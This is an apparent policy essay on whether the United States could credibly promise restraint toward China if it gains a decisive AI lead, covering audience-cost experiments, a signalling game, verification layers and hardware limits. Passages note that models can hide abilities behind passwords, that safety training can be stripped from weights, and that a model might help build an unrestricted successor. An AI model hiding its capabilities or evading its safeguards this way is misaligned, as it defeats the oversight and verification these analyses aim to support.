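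In March 2018 they tested this on a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans. Participants read about an imagined crisis in 2025. In it, China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers as the Senkakus. China said it wanted peaceful relations, but threatened "active measures" if Washington refused. Some participants read that China had the stronger forces in the region, and others that the United States did. All of them read that China had agreed in 2020 to divide another island chain with Vietnam. Some were told that China had since kept to the deal, and others that it had pressed Vietnam for more.

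Participants then judged how likely China was to challenge American forces in the region even if Washington gave in. When China had kept its deal with Vietnam, average confidence in its assurance rose from 1.72 to 2.06 on a scale from 0 to 4. When China was the stronger power, confidence in its assurance fell by 0.18, but belief in its threat rose by 0.40. Keeping the deal had no detectable effect on belief in the threat, and it made participants about 13 per cent less willing to resist China's demand.

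So a state can build a reputation for restraint without making its threats look weak. The good record also helped nearly twice as much as military superiority hurt. But it only brought the average participant to the middle of the scale, where China seemed about as likely to break its word as to keep it. And seeing a government keep one agreement over a few islands may not help a rival much in predicting what that government would do with powerful AI.

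### Who would punish a broken promise?

Tying hands works only if somebody punishes the leader for breaking the commitment. Political scientists use the term "audience costs" for the political damage leaders suffer at home when they go back on a public commitment. A president who threatens war and then does nothing may look weak or incompetent. But voters may be much more forgiving of a president who breaks a promise not to exploit an advantage over a rival.

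Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish their leaders for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit. Voters also can't punish broken promises they don't know about, and governments keep many military uses of AI secret. Voters would be more likely to punish leaders for breaking a promise about AI if they thought the promise protected them, for instance from a war or an accident, than if they saw it as a favour to China.

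*International Reputation Costs and Assurances* (Takei, 2025) reviews earlier experiments, which gave mixed results. In one, Americans disapproved more of a president who had promised to stay out of a conflict and then joined it. In another, the public punished a leader who broke a commitment to peace. But when Takei and a colleague repeated the first experiment in 2023, they did not find the same penalty. Americans may care about such promises only at some times, so the promises are an unreliable guarantee for Beijing.

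The rival must also expect the punishment, or the promise won't reassure it. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, studied what people in a threatened country expect. In October 2025 they asked 1,404 Americans to imagine a dispute over an American military base abroad. In one version, a foreign leader threatened to remove the base by force and then backed down, while in the other the leader made no threat. The share of participants who thought the leader's own people would approve was 28.6 percentage points lower after the empty threat.

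Participants expected about the same penalty whether the foreign country was a democracy or a dictatorship. That is mildly encouraging for China, because it suggests that Americans might believe a Chinese leader can also tie his hands. But the leader in this experiment failed to carry out a threat. Participants might have expected far less anger at home if he had promised to leave the base alone and then seized it.

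Foreign governments and their citizens can punish a broken promise too, by refusing to believe the next one. Takei (2025) tested this by surveying 1,515 Americans in May 2024. They read that either China or Japan had announced a massive military build-up in the 2030s. Half also read that this departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace. Since the build-up was the same in both versions, any difference in responses came from the broken promise. The experiment by Cebul and colleagues couldn't isolate this effect, because China had both broken its agreement and behaved more aggressively in their scenario.

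The share of participants who were likely to believe China's future commitments fell by 18 percentage points when they learned of the broken promise. For Japan, an American ally, it fell by only 5 points, a drop that could be due to chance. On a four-point scale, belief fell by 0.40 for China and 0.16 for Japan.

If the Chinese public reacts similarly, a broken American promise would damage Chinese trust in the United States the most, while America's allies might excuse it. That makes the promise less believable, because Washington depends more on its allies' goodwill than on Beijing's. But all of these experiments used ordinary Americans, and none mentioned AI. Cebul and colleagues expect officials to react in the same direction as the public, since officials tend to think further ahead, but nobody has tested this on the Chinese officials whom Washington would need to convince.

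Takei found that even participants who no longer trusted a country to keep its promises still wanted to cooperate with it on shared problems. A government that breaks a promise might therefore lose some trust but keep most of its partners. The loss of trust may be enough to deter it from cheating over a few islands, but it is small compared with the benefit of a decisive lead in AI.

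## Why a very large lead makes promises hard to believe

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten their survival. They think convincing them would be very hard if everyone was sure the United States would gain that advantage, and easier if its rivals doubted it would.

### Shrinking penalties and changing leaders

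A state makes its promise before it is dominant but has to keep it afterwards, when breaking it would bring much greater gains. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. The penalty for breaking the promise may also shrink relative to the state's income. Suppose a country deposits a tenth of its annual income with a neutral bank and agrees to lose the money if it breaks its word. If AI then makes its economy ten times larger, the deposit is only a hundredth of its income.

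Foreign governments may also lose the power to punish broken promises. States usually have some reason to be honest because they will need each other again, but a dominant state might no longer care whether others trade with it or believe it. Patell and Guest think it would still lose something by ruling as a tyrant when it could have been admired for its prosperity, but they doubt that this alone would hold it back.

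The type shift problem is that the people who gain the advantage may have different goals from those who made the promise. An election can bring in a more aggressive government, and leaders who stay in office can become more ambitious. A promise is even harder to believe if rivals expect such a change as dominance comes closer.

### A game with a dominant leader

Patell and Guest study these problems by adapting a model that Fearon built to analyse threats. It has a leader, whose intentions are hidden, and a rival:

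1. The leader can send a signal of restraint, which has a cost, m.
2. The rival sees the signal and either attacks or waits. A war costs each side c and stops the leader from becoming dominant.
3. If the rival waited, the leader becomes dominant and either exploits its position or refrains.

An aggressive leader gains V_D from exploiting its rival, while a restrained leader gains nothing. The rival loses V_B if it is exploited and nothing if the leader refrains. Because V_B is greater than c, a rival that was certain of being exploited would rather fight.

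The signal can take any of the four forms that Quek described, which differ in when the leader bears the loss and whether it can avoid it by keeping its word. The table shows what an aggressive leader gets under each form after sending the signal.

| Kind of cost | The rival attacks | The leader exploits | The leader refrains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | −c − m | V_D − m | −m |
| Instalment | −c | V_D − m | −m |
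| Tied hands | −c | V_D − m | 0 |
| Reducible | −c − m | V_D − m | 0 |

### Paying in advance proves nothing

Suppose each side would lose 20 in a war, and an aggressive leader would gain 100 by exploiting its rival, which would lose 100. The rival will attack unless it sees a convincing signal.

A restrained leader would give up as much as 20 to send a signal that prevented the war. An aggressive leader would give up as much as 120, because preventing the war would spare it a loss of 20 and let it gain 100 later. It would therefore copy any gesture that a restrained leader was willing to make. Only an aggressive leader would make a gesture that meant sacrificing 50, since a restrained one would lose less by fighting.

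Kydd's method of reassurance fails here because an aggressive leader gains more from preventing the war than a non-aggressive one does, and both give up the same amount to make the gesture. Sunk and instalment costs also don't change what the leader does once it is dominant, because it bears them whether or not it exploits the rival.

This weakens the argument that accepting inspections reassures a rival because it is a sacrifice. What the inspectors find might still reassure the rival, but the model leaves that out.

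### A penalty that is large enough

Tied hands and reducible costs work differently because the leader can avoid or recover the cost by refraining. An aggressive leader will refrain if m is at least V_D, which means a penalty of at least 100 in the example. Both types then make and keep the promise, so the rival can rely on it without knowing which type it faces.

A penalty of 60 would leave the aggressive leader with a gain of 40, so a rival that knew the numbers would ignore the promise. A rival that was unsure of them might still give it some weight. If it thought an aggressive leader was equally likely to value exploitation at 50 or at 100, a penalty of 60 would halve the risk, because it would deter only a leader that valued exploitation at 50.

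A leader who keeps the promise never suffers the penalty for breaking it, so a restrained government could agree to an enormous one. But it is hard to find anyone both willing and able to impose the penalty, since voters might not want to and foreign governments might lack the power.

A deposit doesn't depend on anyone's anger, and Patell and Guest consider reducible costs, such as deposits, among the more promising signals. But the leader loses more if a deposit fails to convince the rival. In their model, a leader that has put up 100 loses 120 if the rival attacks anyway, compared with 20 if it had only tied its hands. Before paying, a leader would want to know that the rival believed in the arrangement.

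### When an aggressive leader would refuse to promise

So far, the rival can't tell from any of the four signals whether the leader is restrained or aggressive. If only restrained leaders made the promise, the rival would wait whenever it heard the promise, so every aggressive leader would make it too. Even an aggressive leader who could never profit from breaking the promise would rather make it than fight a war.

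Even with a very large lead, a promise of restraint can be believable if an aggressive leader would be afraid to leave its advantage unused, because the rival might build its own powerful AI and catch up. Patell and Guest model this fear as a loss, r, that only an aggressive leader suffers if it refrains. With tied hands or reducible costs, the rival can then tell the types of leader apart if r is at least c and m is at least V_D + c.

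In the example, r must be at least 20 and the penalty at least 120. Suppose r is 30 and the penalty is 125. An aggressive leader that made the promise would later lose 25 by breaking it or 30 by keeping it. It would rather fight now and lose 20, so it doesn't promise. A restrained leader promises, keeps its word and loses nothing.

Most aggressive governments would probably rather make a promise and look for a way around it later than go to war at once. The same fear of being overtaken also makes an aggressive leader harder to restrain. A penalty of 100 was enough before, but if the leader would lose 30 by refraining, the penalty must be at least 130 to stop it from exploiting its lead. Burdette and Demelash find that states seem more likely to fight to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one, which suggests that this fear could matter.

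### Does a new leader undo the promise?

Patell and Guest then add a chance, p, that a restrained leader becomes aggressive after sending the signal. They calculate that the rival will wait only if p is at most c/V_B, or 0.2 in the example. In their view, such a change can undo even the outcome in which both types of leader tie their hands and keep the promise.

Their calculation doesn't support that conclusion. In that outcome, the penalty is large enough to restrain an aggressive leader, so it also restrains a leader who turns aggressive later. If the penalty is 110 and exploitation is worth 100, breaking the promise means a net loss of 10, whoever is in charge.

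Drift matters if the new leader would gain more from exploitation than the penalty would take away. A leader who valued exploitation at 150 would gain 40 by breaking the promise. The rival should then wait if it puts the chance of such a leader at 15 per cent, but attack if it puts the chance at 30 per cent. Patell and Guest mention that one could model changing incentives instead of a changing type, which would make their point better than their equations do.

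Their calculation does fit some cases in which the types separate. With r at 30 and a penalty of 125, an aggressive leader reveals itself by refusing to promise. But a restrained leader who promises and later turns aggressive will break its promise, because it would lose 25 by breaking it and 30 by keeping it. The rival could therefore judge the leader correctly when the promise is made and still suffer if the leader later changes.

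The danger grows with time. If there were a 5 per cent chance each year that a leader the penalty could not restrain would take over permanently, the total chance would pass 20 per cent in the fifth year. A new government might also repeal the penalty, which the model doesn't account for. A lasting promise therefore needs a penalty that is well above what today's leaders would gain by breaking the promise and hard for their successors to remove.

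### How much difference doubt makes

The game assumes that the leader will become dominant if the rival waits, but real governments can't be sure of this. In the example, the rival loses 20 by fighting and would lose 100 if exploited, so it should wait if it thinks the chance of exploitation is 20 per cent or less.

Suppose the rival thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that AI can make any country dominant, a 50 per cent chance that the leader would achieve dominance if it is possible, and a 40 per cent chance that it would then exploit its position. Multiplying these gives a 10 per cent chance of exploitation, and the rival waits. Now suppose a breakthrough removes the first two doubts. The risk rises to 40 per cent and the rival attacks, although its opinion of the leader's intentions hasn't changed.

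| Chance that the leader becomes dominant | Highest chance of exploitation, once dominant, at which the rival waits |
|---|---|
| 20% or less | Any |
| 25% | 80% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 100% | 20% |

A rival can tolerate a leader it deeply distrusts if it thinks the leader is unlikely to become dominant. As the leader's dominance becomes more certain, the rival needs to trust it much more, while the leader's reasons for keeping its word weaken.

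Fearon's argument about nuclear weapons is one reason to doubt that dominance is possible. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the American AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to disable a rival's arsenal before the rival noticed and intervened. A sudden leap in capability might catch China unprepared, but IAPS would find that surprising after fairly steady progress.

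Patell and Guest conclude that restraint could be particularly effective under such uncertainty, though in the example a promise changes the rival's decision only if it lowers the risk from above 20 per cent to below it. At a risk of 10 per cent, the rival would have waited without any promise. But if the chance of dominance were one in four, a promise that cut the chance of exploitation from 90 to 70 per cent would change the decision, because the total risk would fall from about 23 to about 18 per cent.

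The limit of 20 per cent also depends on how much the rival would lose by attacking. If it could stop the leader through secret sabotage and lose only 5, it would tolerate a risk of no more than 5 per cent. A promise good enough to prevent a war might then fail to prevent sabotage.

### What Washington could change now

For the near future, Patell and Guest propose combining several modest measures, since none would be enough alone. Some are technical, such as building respect for other countries' sovereignty into AI systems. Others would change how the US government talks to its rivals and decides to use force.

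A state can make promises in regular diplomacy whether or not it means them, but regular talks could still help with the type shift problem, the risk that a state's aims will change. If American officials repeated the same aims year after year, their rivals would have some evidence that those aims had not changed. Washington could also use the talks to find out whether its rivals believed its promises. Otherwise it might not learn that those promises had failed until an attack came.

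The president could appoint people known for caution about using force. But foreign governments might not notice such appointments, and a cautious official could behave differently once the country was dominant. The next president could also replace that official, so appointments are some evidence of how cautious the current government is but hardly bind its successors.

Laws can outlast the leaders who pass them. Patell and Guest suggest giving Congress more control over a first strike, by which they mean any attack, nuclear or not, designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation. Under existing law, presidents have ordered limited military action without asking Congress first, then reported it within 48 hours. They are supposed to end hostilities within 60 days unless Congress approves, but government lawyers argued that the 2011 air strikes in Libya did not count as "hostilities". The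 Trump administration likewise held that it didn't need approval to strike Iran's nuclear programme in 2025.

Reformers would have to write such a law with AI in mind. A bill from 2014 would have required the president to consult Congress about combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. It might not have covered an AI-enabled first strike, which might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour.

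Secret operations are harder to control. In extraordinary circumstances, the president can limit notice of a covert action to eight senior members of Congress, and can renew that limit after 180 days. The defence secretary can limit reports on the most secret weapons programmes to a few committee leaders and their staff. Patell and Guest suggest tightening the rules on covert action and barring the defence secretary from limiting reports on weapons that AI helped to develop. Such reforms could increase opposition at home to breaking a promise, because Congress can object to a first strike only if it knows about it.

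The measures could also backfire, because Beijing might infer from a new rule about AI-derived weapons that Washington expected to have some soon. Patell and Guest think the benefits would probably outweigh this risk, since the rule would be only weak evidence of a coming decisive advantage. Even so, the reforms would mainly add political penalties, which the power shift problem makes too small.

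### The case for restraint in 2026

American experts who favour restraint mean different things by the word. In *AI and Grand Strategy*, published in January 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen use it for a foreign policy with fewer military commitments and more attention to the economy. They argue that China's pursuit of AI dominance is not an existential threat, because nuclear deterrence and a favourable position keep the United States safe. A gap in AI would matter only if it was large enough to undermine that safety.

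A government that believed this might see less to gain from dominating China, which would make its promises easier to keep. But CSIS also recommends lighter regulation and heavy investment to expand American AI, and expects drones to replace many soldiers. Beijing could read those policies as preparation for a decisive lead and for wars with few American casualties. The essay notes that the first year of Trump's second term included overseas raids and threats to seize land. A Chinese analyst estimating America's type would probably give those public actions more weight than an essay about restraint.

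In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He also wants the United States to show restraint with new AI capabilities, so that others don't think it plans to subjugate them. He accepts that the two governments trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem.

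Mazarr is more hopeful because he doubts that the game's last step will come. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small advances, at different times in different fields. Discoveries would also take years to test and manufacture, so no country would suddenly be able to dominate the rest. Two months after his essay appeared, Mythos Preview brought a sharp jump in hacking ability. The jump was sudden, but it came in one field, which fits his expectation of uneven progress.

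His strategy centres on resilience. Both sides would protect their infrastructure and keep the ability to retaliate, so neither could expect to get away with an attack. In the game, this would make exploitation less profitable for the leader and less harmful to the rival. If V_D and V_B both fell from 100 to 50, a penalty of 50 would be enough to restrain an aggressive leader, and the rival would tolerate a 40 per cent risk instead of 20 per cent.

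That benefit depends on whose resilience improves. Protecting American data centres makes a Chinese attack less likely to succeed, but it does not protect China from a dominant United States. Beijing would find American promises easier to believe if it were confident that China could survive an attack, but few American strategists would want to help give it that confidence.

Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy, which also relies on resilience, raises a similar difficulty. It aims partly to give American decision-makers as many long-term options as possible, but a binding promise works by taking options away. A government could protect its AI industry and also bind itself, but the more freedom it kept for later, the less its promise would reassure rivals.

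### Is restraint a concession to China?

The opposing view is that the United States should accept no binding limits. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China wants limits on AI because it intends to cheat while American courts make American companies obey, and because it is behind in important areas and slowing everyone else down would help it catch up. They compare the cheating they expect to German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of Cold War agreements. They see "going as quickly as possible" as the only plausible way to keep America's advantage.

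Much of this doesn't apply to the restraint that Patell and Guest propose, which is a promise about how the United States would use its power. The promise doesn't require slower development, and China couldn't undermine it by cheating, since China would have promised nothing. It is also modest, in that it includes commitments the United States has already made, such as its pledge in the UN Charter to respect other countries' sovereignty.

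If Dodge and Hochberg are right that American institutions enforce agreements, rivals have a reason to believe American promises. That reason would be strongest where courts could act, but courts are much less likely to stop a secret military operation.

Their alternative could also provoke the attack it is meant to deter. They want the United States to have "escalation dominance", the ability to prevail however far a conflict escalates. To Beijing, that may look much like the advantage it fears. Suppose the rival in the example thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the leader would exploit a dominant position. If faster development raised the chance of dominance from 25 to 60 per cent, the overall risk of exploitation would rise from 10 to 24 per cent, and the rival would attack.

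Restraint has drawbacks, though. A ban on first strikes could make it harder for the United States to defend an ally, but an exception for allies could become an excuse for aggression. Patell and Guest note that the United States partly justified its 2025 strikes on Iran as defending another country. They also warn that adversaries could use America's ability to make binding commitments to press for more of them. They would have the United States agree only to reasonable demands, such as respect for sovereignty. That limit might be hard to keep in a crisis, when a rival could present each new demand as a condition for not attacking.

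Dodge and Hochberg have a stronger argument about formal limits on both countries, because the United States would depend on China's compliance. Governments had made little progress towards such limits by June 2026. Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement between Washington and Beijing and thought that only money and physical limits were holding back the race.

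### When is a lead big enough to slow down?

A leader could avoid some of these problems by slowing development so that it didn't become dominant. In the autumn of 2026, Americans debated this under the name "pacing". Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, and should therefore keep that lead as large as possible.

This advice could delay restraint indefinitely. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian thinks anxiety about China drives the debate more than measurements do. Chinese models have repeatedly tested behind American ones, yet Americans keep hearing that China is about to catch up.

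The United States may already lead China in AI by enough to make its promises hard to believe. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't learn from American progress. If American companies held back new models for six months, Chinese developers would also have to wait longer to learn from them, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power or on the use of AI in AI research would shrink the American lead, but probably not eliminate it.

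A slowdown that preserves the American lead reassures Americans but gives China little reason to feel safer. It gives both governments more time, but it may leave the chance of American dominance almost as high as before. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who see both the calls to slow down and the calls to press on as ways of containing China. State media have an interest in saying so, but they can cite Amodei's stated aim of keeping the lead as large as possible as good evidence.

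Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects Beijing to reject any pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. He thinks Washington should be ready to use threats to encourage a mutual deal. Threats might get China to negotiate, but a leader that uses its power to extract an agreement also gives its rival a reason to expect more demands later. The Global Times commentary *US should not view AI devt through lens of ‘hegemonic preservation’* (October 2026) warns that Washington could use the language of arms control to make its lead permanent, and calls for constraints that bind both countries.

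## Restraint that can be checked or cannot be undone

Rules binding both countries would calm their fears only if each could check that the other obeyed them. The leading country could go further and give up the ability to break its promises. That may be necessary if its lead is very large, because Patell and Guest's game suggests that ordinary promises are hardest to believe in that case.

### What a rival has to know

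Suppose Washington promised that no American AI would help disable China's nuclear weapons. To trust this promise, according to Patell and Guest, Beijing would have to believe that the powerful American systems it knew about couldn't or wouldn't help with such an attack, and that there were no others.

Beijing could test the systems it knew about, but a developer might train a model to hide an ability until someone entered a password. A model could also be changed after passing every test. Developers use extra training to teach models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo it. So Beijing would need to know that the Americans were still running the version it had tested.

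Showing that there are no secret systems is harder, because even a hundred searches could miss a hidden data centre. An essay in Lawfare points out that a nuclear-armed state can deliberately hide what it does. To rule out secret projects, China might have to track large amounts of computing power across the United States, which is far more intrusive than testing a few named models.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, divide the problem further. States would declare their large AI data centres and what they used them for. Inspectors would then have four questions:

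- Did the declared work happen as described?
- Did that work follow the rules?
- Did the declared data centres also do undeclared work?
- Were there hidden data centres, or large numbers of chips scattered among small sites?

A state that wanted to cheat would look for the weakest check. If inspectors had a 90 per cent chance of catching the first three kinds of cheating but only a 30 per cent chance of finding a hidden data centre, the state would build one. Better tests of known models would then barely improve the chance of catching it.

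### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle be used to answer all four questions. The table gives their mid-2025 assessment.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep signed records of what they run | Hackers or manufacturers might defeat them | Limited versions exist, but are probably hackable |
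| Network taps | Devices sample the data that chips exchange | The best versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips | Needs research |
| Power meters and other sensors | Readings show whether chips do more work than their owner declared | Small violations disappear in the margin of error | Needs research |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees can safely report violations, perhaps for a reward | A small, loyal team may keep the secret | Could start soon |
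| Interviews with staff | Inspectors look for inconsistent answers | Some people lie well | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries can't easily check the findings | Already in use |

Several mediocre layers of verification could together make a good system. If each of the six had a 30 per cent chance of catching a violation, and they failed independently, together they would catch it 88 per cent of the time. They would not be fully independent, since a state that could keep its engineers quiet would probably also be good at tampering with meters. But tampering would involve more people, any of whom might reveal it.

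The technical layers would work best together. For example, inspectors could rerun random parts of a model's training on computers they trusted and check that they got roughly the same result. Power meters would show whether the data centre had used much more electricity than the declared training needed. Neither check would need special features inside the AI chips, which is an advantage because such features have a poor record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high security certification.

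How well whistleblowers and interviews can expose violations depends on how many people know about a project. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. These numbers could fall as AI takes over more research. Baker and colleagues suggest training AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them, but someone could remove that training.

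Inspectors could look for hidden data centres by tracking random samples of AI chips from the factory until their destruction, which would make it harder to gather thousands in secret. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a guide from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to an earlier paper on verification, lists things it helps to know, including where AI chips are, how people use them and what the resulting models can do. Satellites could also help find hidden data centres. A state could evade them by building underwater, but few companies know how to do that, and their employees might report it.

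Chips that companies have already sold are harder to trace. By one estimate, Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023 alone. Replacing them with more secure ones at $30,000 each would cost about $120 billion.

Hiding a project will also get easier as chips improve and developers learn to do more with fewer of them. If the number of chips needed for a given ability halved every year, a project that takes 10,000 today would take about 300 in five years. Baker and colleagues therefore doubt that verification could keep any ability out of reach for ever, but they think it could give states time to understand the newest systems and build defences before the abilities spread.

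### Data centres are easier to check than weapons

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judge that in 2025 states couldn't verify rules for AI in data centres, but that they could after five years of serious effort. They think engineers might design, build and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months. New security features inside chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's AI hardware, because manufacturers would have to redesign the chips and owners would have to buy the new ones.

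The estimate of several months looks optimistic. Baker and colleagues note that precise checks might need a device for every chip, or millions in total. One per rack of servers would be cheaper but would miss more. They also found that little or no work was being done on most of the technical problems in early 2025. One project to build verification hardware had received $4.1 million in grants the year before, a tiny fraction of the cost of replacing the chips. The two reports share an author, Miles Brundage, so their agreement that verification is possible is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be.

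Rules for AI-enabled weapons are much harder to verify. Harack and colleagues think states could verify them only to a very limited extent today, and still only to a limited extent after five years of effort. Weapons move around, and armies don't want foreigners to examine them.

Patell and Guest propose that the United States promise to limit how it uses its power. A rival could check a limit on development by watching large data centres, but a limit on use is harder to check because it also covers drones, submarines and hackers. For this reason, Harack and colleagues prefer agreements about the sources of power. They compare AI chips to coal and steel, which European countries agreed to manage together in the 1950s and which are easier to supervise than tanks.

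Baker and colleagues concentrate on operations that use thousands of chips for several months. This would include training a leading model, but a finished model might plan a damaging cyberattack with far fewer chips. They think network taps and security features in chips might eventually detect operations that small, but power meters and interviews probably would not.

### When inspection gives away too much

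A state may refuse inspections even if it has nothing illegal to hide. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that inspectors need to see enough to catch cheating, but may also see secrets that would help their own state win a war. Suppose China needed ten inspections a year to feel safe, while the United States thought that more than six would expose too much, so no number would satisfy both. If new equipment halved how much each visit revealed, the United States could accept twelve, making a deal possible.

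Harack and colleagues give two historical examples. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors because he feared they would expose his security services to foreign powers that might attack him. The treaty that bans biological weapons has no formal inspection system, partly because inspectors would have to look deep into the civilian biotechnology industry and might learn its trade secrets.

This trade-off is especially sharp for AI, because an inspector who copies a model's weights has taken the model itself, which can't happen when an inspector looks at a missile. A leader with a large lead would lose the most from such a leak. Data centre locations are less sensitive, and the superpowers told each other where their nuclear bases were during the Cold War, but a list of American data centres would still help a rival that was considering sabotage.

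In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that arms control is hardest when inspectors can't easily tell a technology's civilian uses from its military ones and the technology is common throughout the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors then have to look more closely, and because the technology is so widespread, a closer look reveals more that has nothing to do with the agreement. General-purpose AI is widely used, and its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart.

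Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be an exception. They expect it to look very different from civilian AI and to be separate from the rest of the economy, so states could ban it without inspecting every business that uses AI. That would probably be true of a secret government laboratory, but it is less true of today's leading developers, because they sell their models to millions of customers and use the income and the same kinds of chips to build more powerful ones. Inspectors might struggle to tell when a better commercial model had become a superintelligence project.

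Technology might make the trade-off less severe. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where Harack works, describes the ideal as proof that a state follows the rules while both sides' most important secrets stay safe. Harack and colleagues propose a way to come close to it:

1. As a data centre works, its equipment produces a short code for each piece of data. The code doesn't reveal the data, but any later change to the data would no longer match it.
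2. The owner sends the encrypted data to a neutral data centre that both states built and guard together.
3. Computers there check that the data match the codes, then run the other state's secret tests on them.
4. Only the result comes out, for instance "pass" or "fail".

The UK's AI Security Institute has already used related technology to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic. But a British agency and a willing company can cooperate much more easily than two rival states. Outside evaluators working inside companies face a similar limit, because a rival government must consider that the company, its suppliers and its government might be working together to deceive it. The host of the neutral data centre might also leave the agreement and seize it.

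### Models that refuse to help

Verification can show a rival what the leader is doing now, but not what the next president will want. Patell and Guest therefore also consider foreclosure guarantees, steps that make a threatening action very hard or impossible even if the leader later wants to take it. A state could try to build AI that lacks the abilities needed to dominate others, or AI that has them but always refuses to use them that way.

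Developers would have to work deliberately to keep dangerous abilities out of an AI model, because these may appear as a by-product of general intelligence. Even a model that couldn't design weapons might discover a new material or a better engine that human engineers could use in a missile. A rule strict enough to prevent this might also block much useful science.

The easiest step is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into a model specification, the document in which a developer describes how a model should behave. The developer would then train the model to follow it, so that the model would refuse a general's request for a plan to conquer another country. The United States has already pledged to respect sovereignty in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué with China.

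The training is the weak point, because users often get models to do things their developers tried to prevent, and the government could keep a version without the rule. Patell and Guest suggest public procedures for changing the specification, audits if anyone removes the rule, and strict limits on who can use unrestricted versions. These would make cheating harder but not impossible. The two countries would also have to agree on what the rule meant. Beijing considers Taiwan part of China, so it might see a model that helped defend the island as violating Chinese sovereignty.

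Developers could write such a rule today, and it would be a modest signal of restraint, but a model that could never break it is still speculative.

### Chips with built-in limits

A chip could enforce a rule even if the model running on it would not. Engineers have proposed "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", devices that would check each job against rules the states had agreed on and block any that broke them. Baker and colleagues describe a variant in which a chip would slow down unless it regularly received a signed licence confirming that its owner was following the rules. A hidden data centre would soon become useless, even if nobody found it.

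Such limits would fail if the owner could tamper with the chips or had enough old ones without the device. They would also do little about a permitted research project that happened to produce a weapon. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology might still need several years of development.

Licences could also create a new threat. If China could refuse licences for American chips, it could shut down much of the American economy in a crisis. Baker and colleagues suggest that each country could issue its own licences using a small set of chips that the other side monitored. China would then know which American chips had licences but couldn't turn them off. This would protect the United States from blackmail, but China could only detect violations, no longer prevent them.

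### Chips held in escrow abroad

Patell and Guest call their remaining proposals speculative. They think the United States is very unlikely to accept them today, and they aren't sure it should.

A state can back a promise of restraint by leaving a deposit with a neutral party. If the deposit is money, it is hard to know when to return it. If the United States got its money back after ten years, it could attack the next day. AI chips might solve this problem because their owner can use them while they remain on deposit. The United States could keep a large number of them in a country it didn't control and use them over the internet. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them.

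The United States might send soldiers to take the chips back. If it would gain 100 by exploiting its rival and had an even chance of recovering the chips, it would need chips worth at least 200 abroad for the expected loss to match the gain. The host could make recovery less likely by destroying the chips as soon as an attack began, so that American forces had to strike the rival and the host at the same time. The value of the chips held abroad would also have to grow with the American economy.

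The host country is another weak point. It would have to be strong enough to resist American pressure and trustworthy enough that Washington didn't fear losing the chips for no reason, and few countries are both.

### Weapons that can only defend

In 1987 the engineer K. Eric Drexler described "active shields", weapons with built-in limits on their use in attack. A computer would unlock the weapon only if sensor data indicated that an enemy had attacked. Many nuclear weapons already have locks against unauthorised use, but those locks don't restrain the government that owns them.

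An active shield is only as reliable as its method for detecting who attacked first. Its owner could fake an enemy attack to unlock it, and an enemy could hide a real attack to keep it locked. Each side would also have a reason to propose conditions that it secretly knew how to fake. A simpler rule might work better, such as having a missile disable itself on entering a rival's airspace. This would only require detecting the missile's location, which is easier than working out who started a war.

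Most of the American arsenal would need such locks, since a few defensive missiles would do little to reassure a rival that still faced thousands of ordinary ones. The rival would also have to check that the locks were real and that the United States wasn't building replacements without them, which is the kind of inspection armies resist most.

### Penalties that nobody has to impose

The last proposal would punish a first strike automatically. If sensors detected one by the United States, a switch might cut the power to its most important military data centres, without any voter, judge or foreign government having to act. Similarly, under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, if a party reported a serious violation, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

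A false alarm could be disastrous, and a one-in-1,000 chance of one each day would mean about a 31 per cent chance of at least one in a year. An enemy might also forge evidence of an American attack, so that the system disarmed the United States just before the enemy attacked. An emergency override would reduce these dangers, but a dominant leader might use it to escape punishment. A temporary penalty would make a mistake less damaging, but a short one might not deter a state that expected to win quickly.

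### Successor systems and bad rules

All these guarantees could fail if the United States built something new without them. AI makes this more likely because today's systems already help develop the next ones. A model might refuse to attack another country but still help create a successor that would not refuse.

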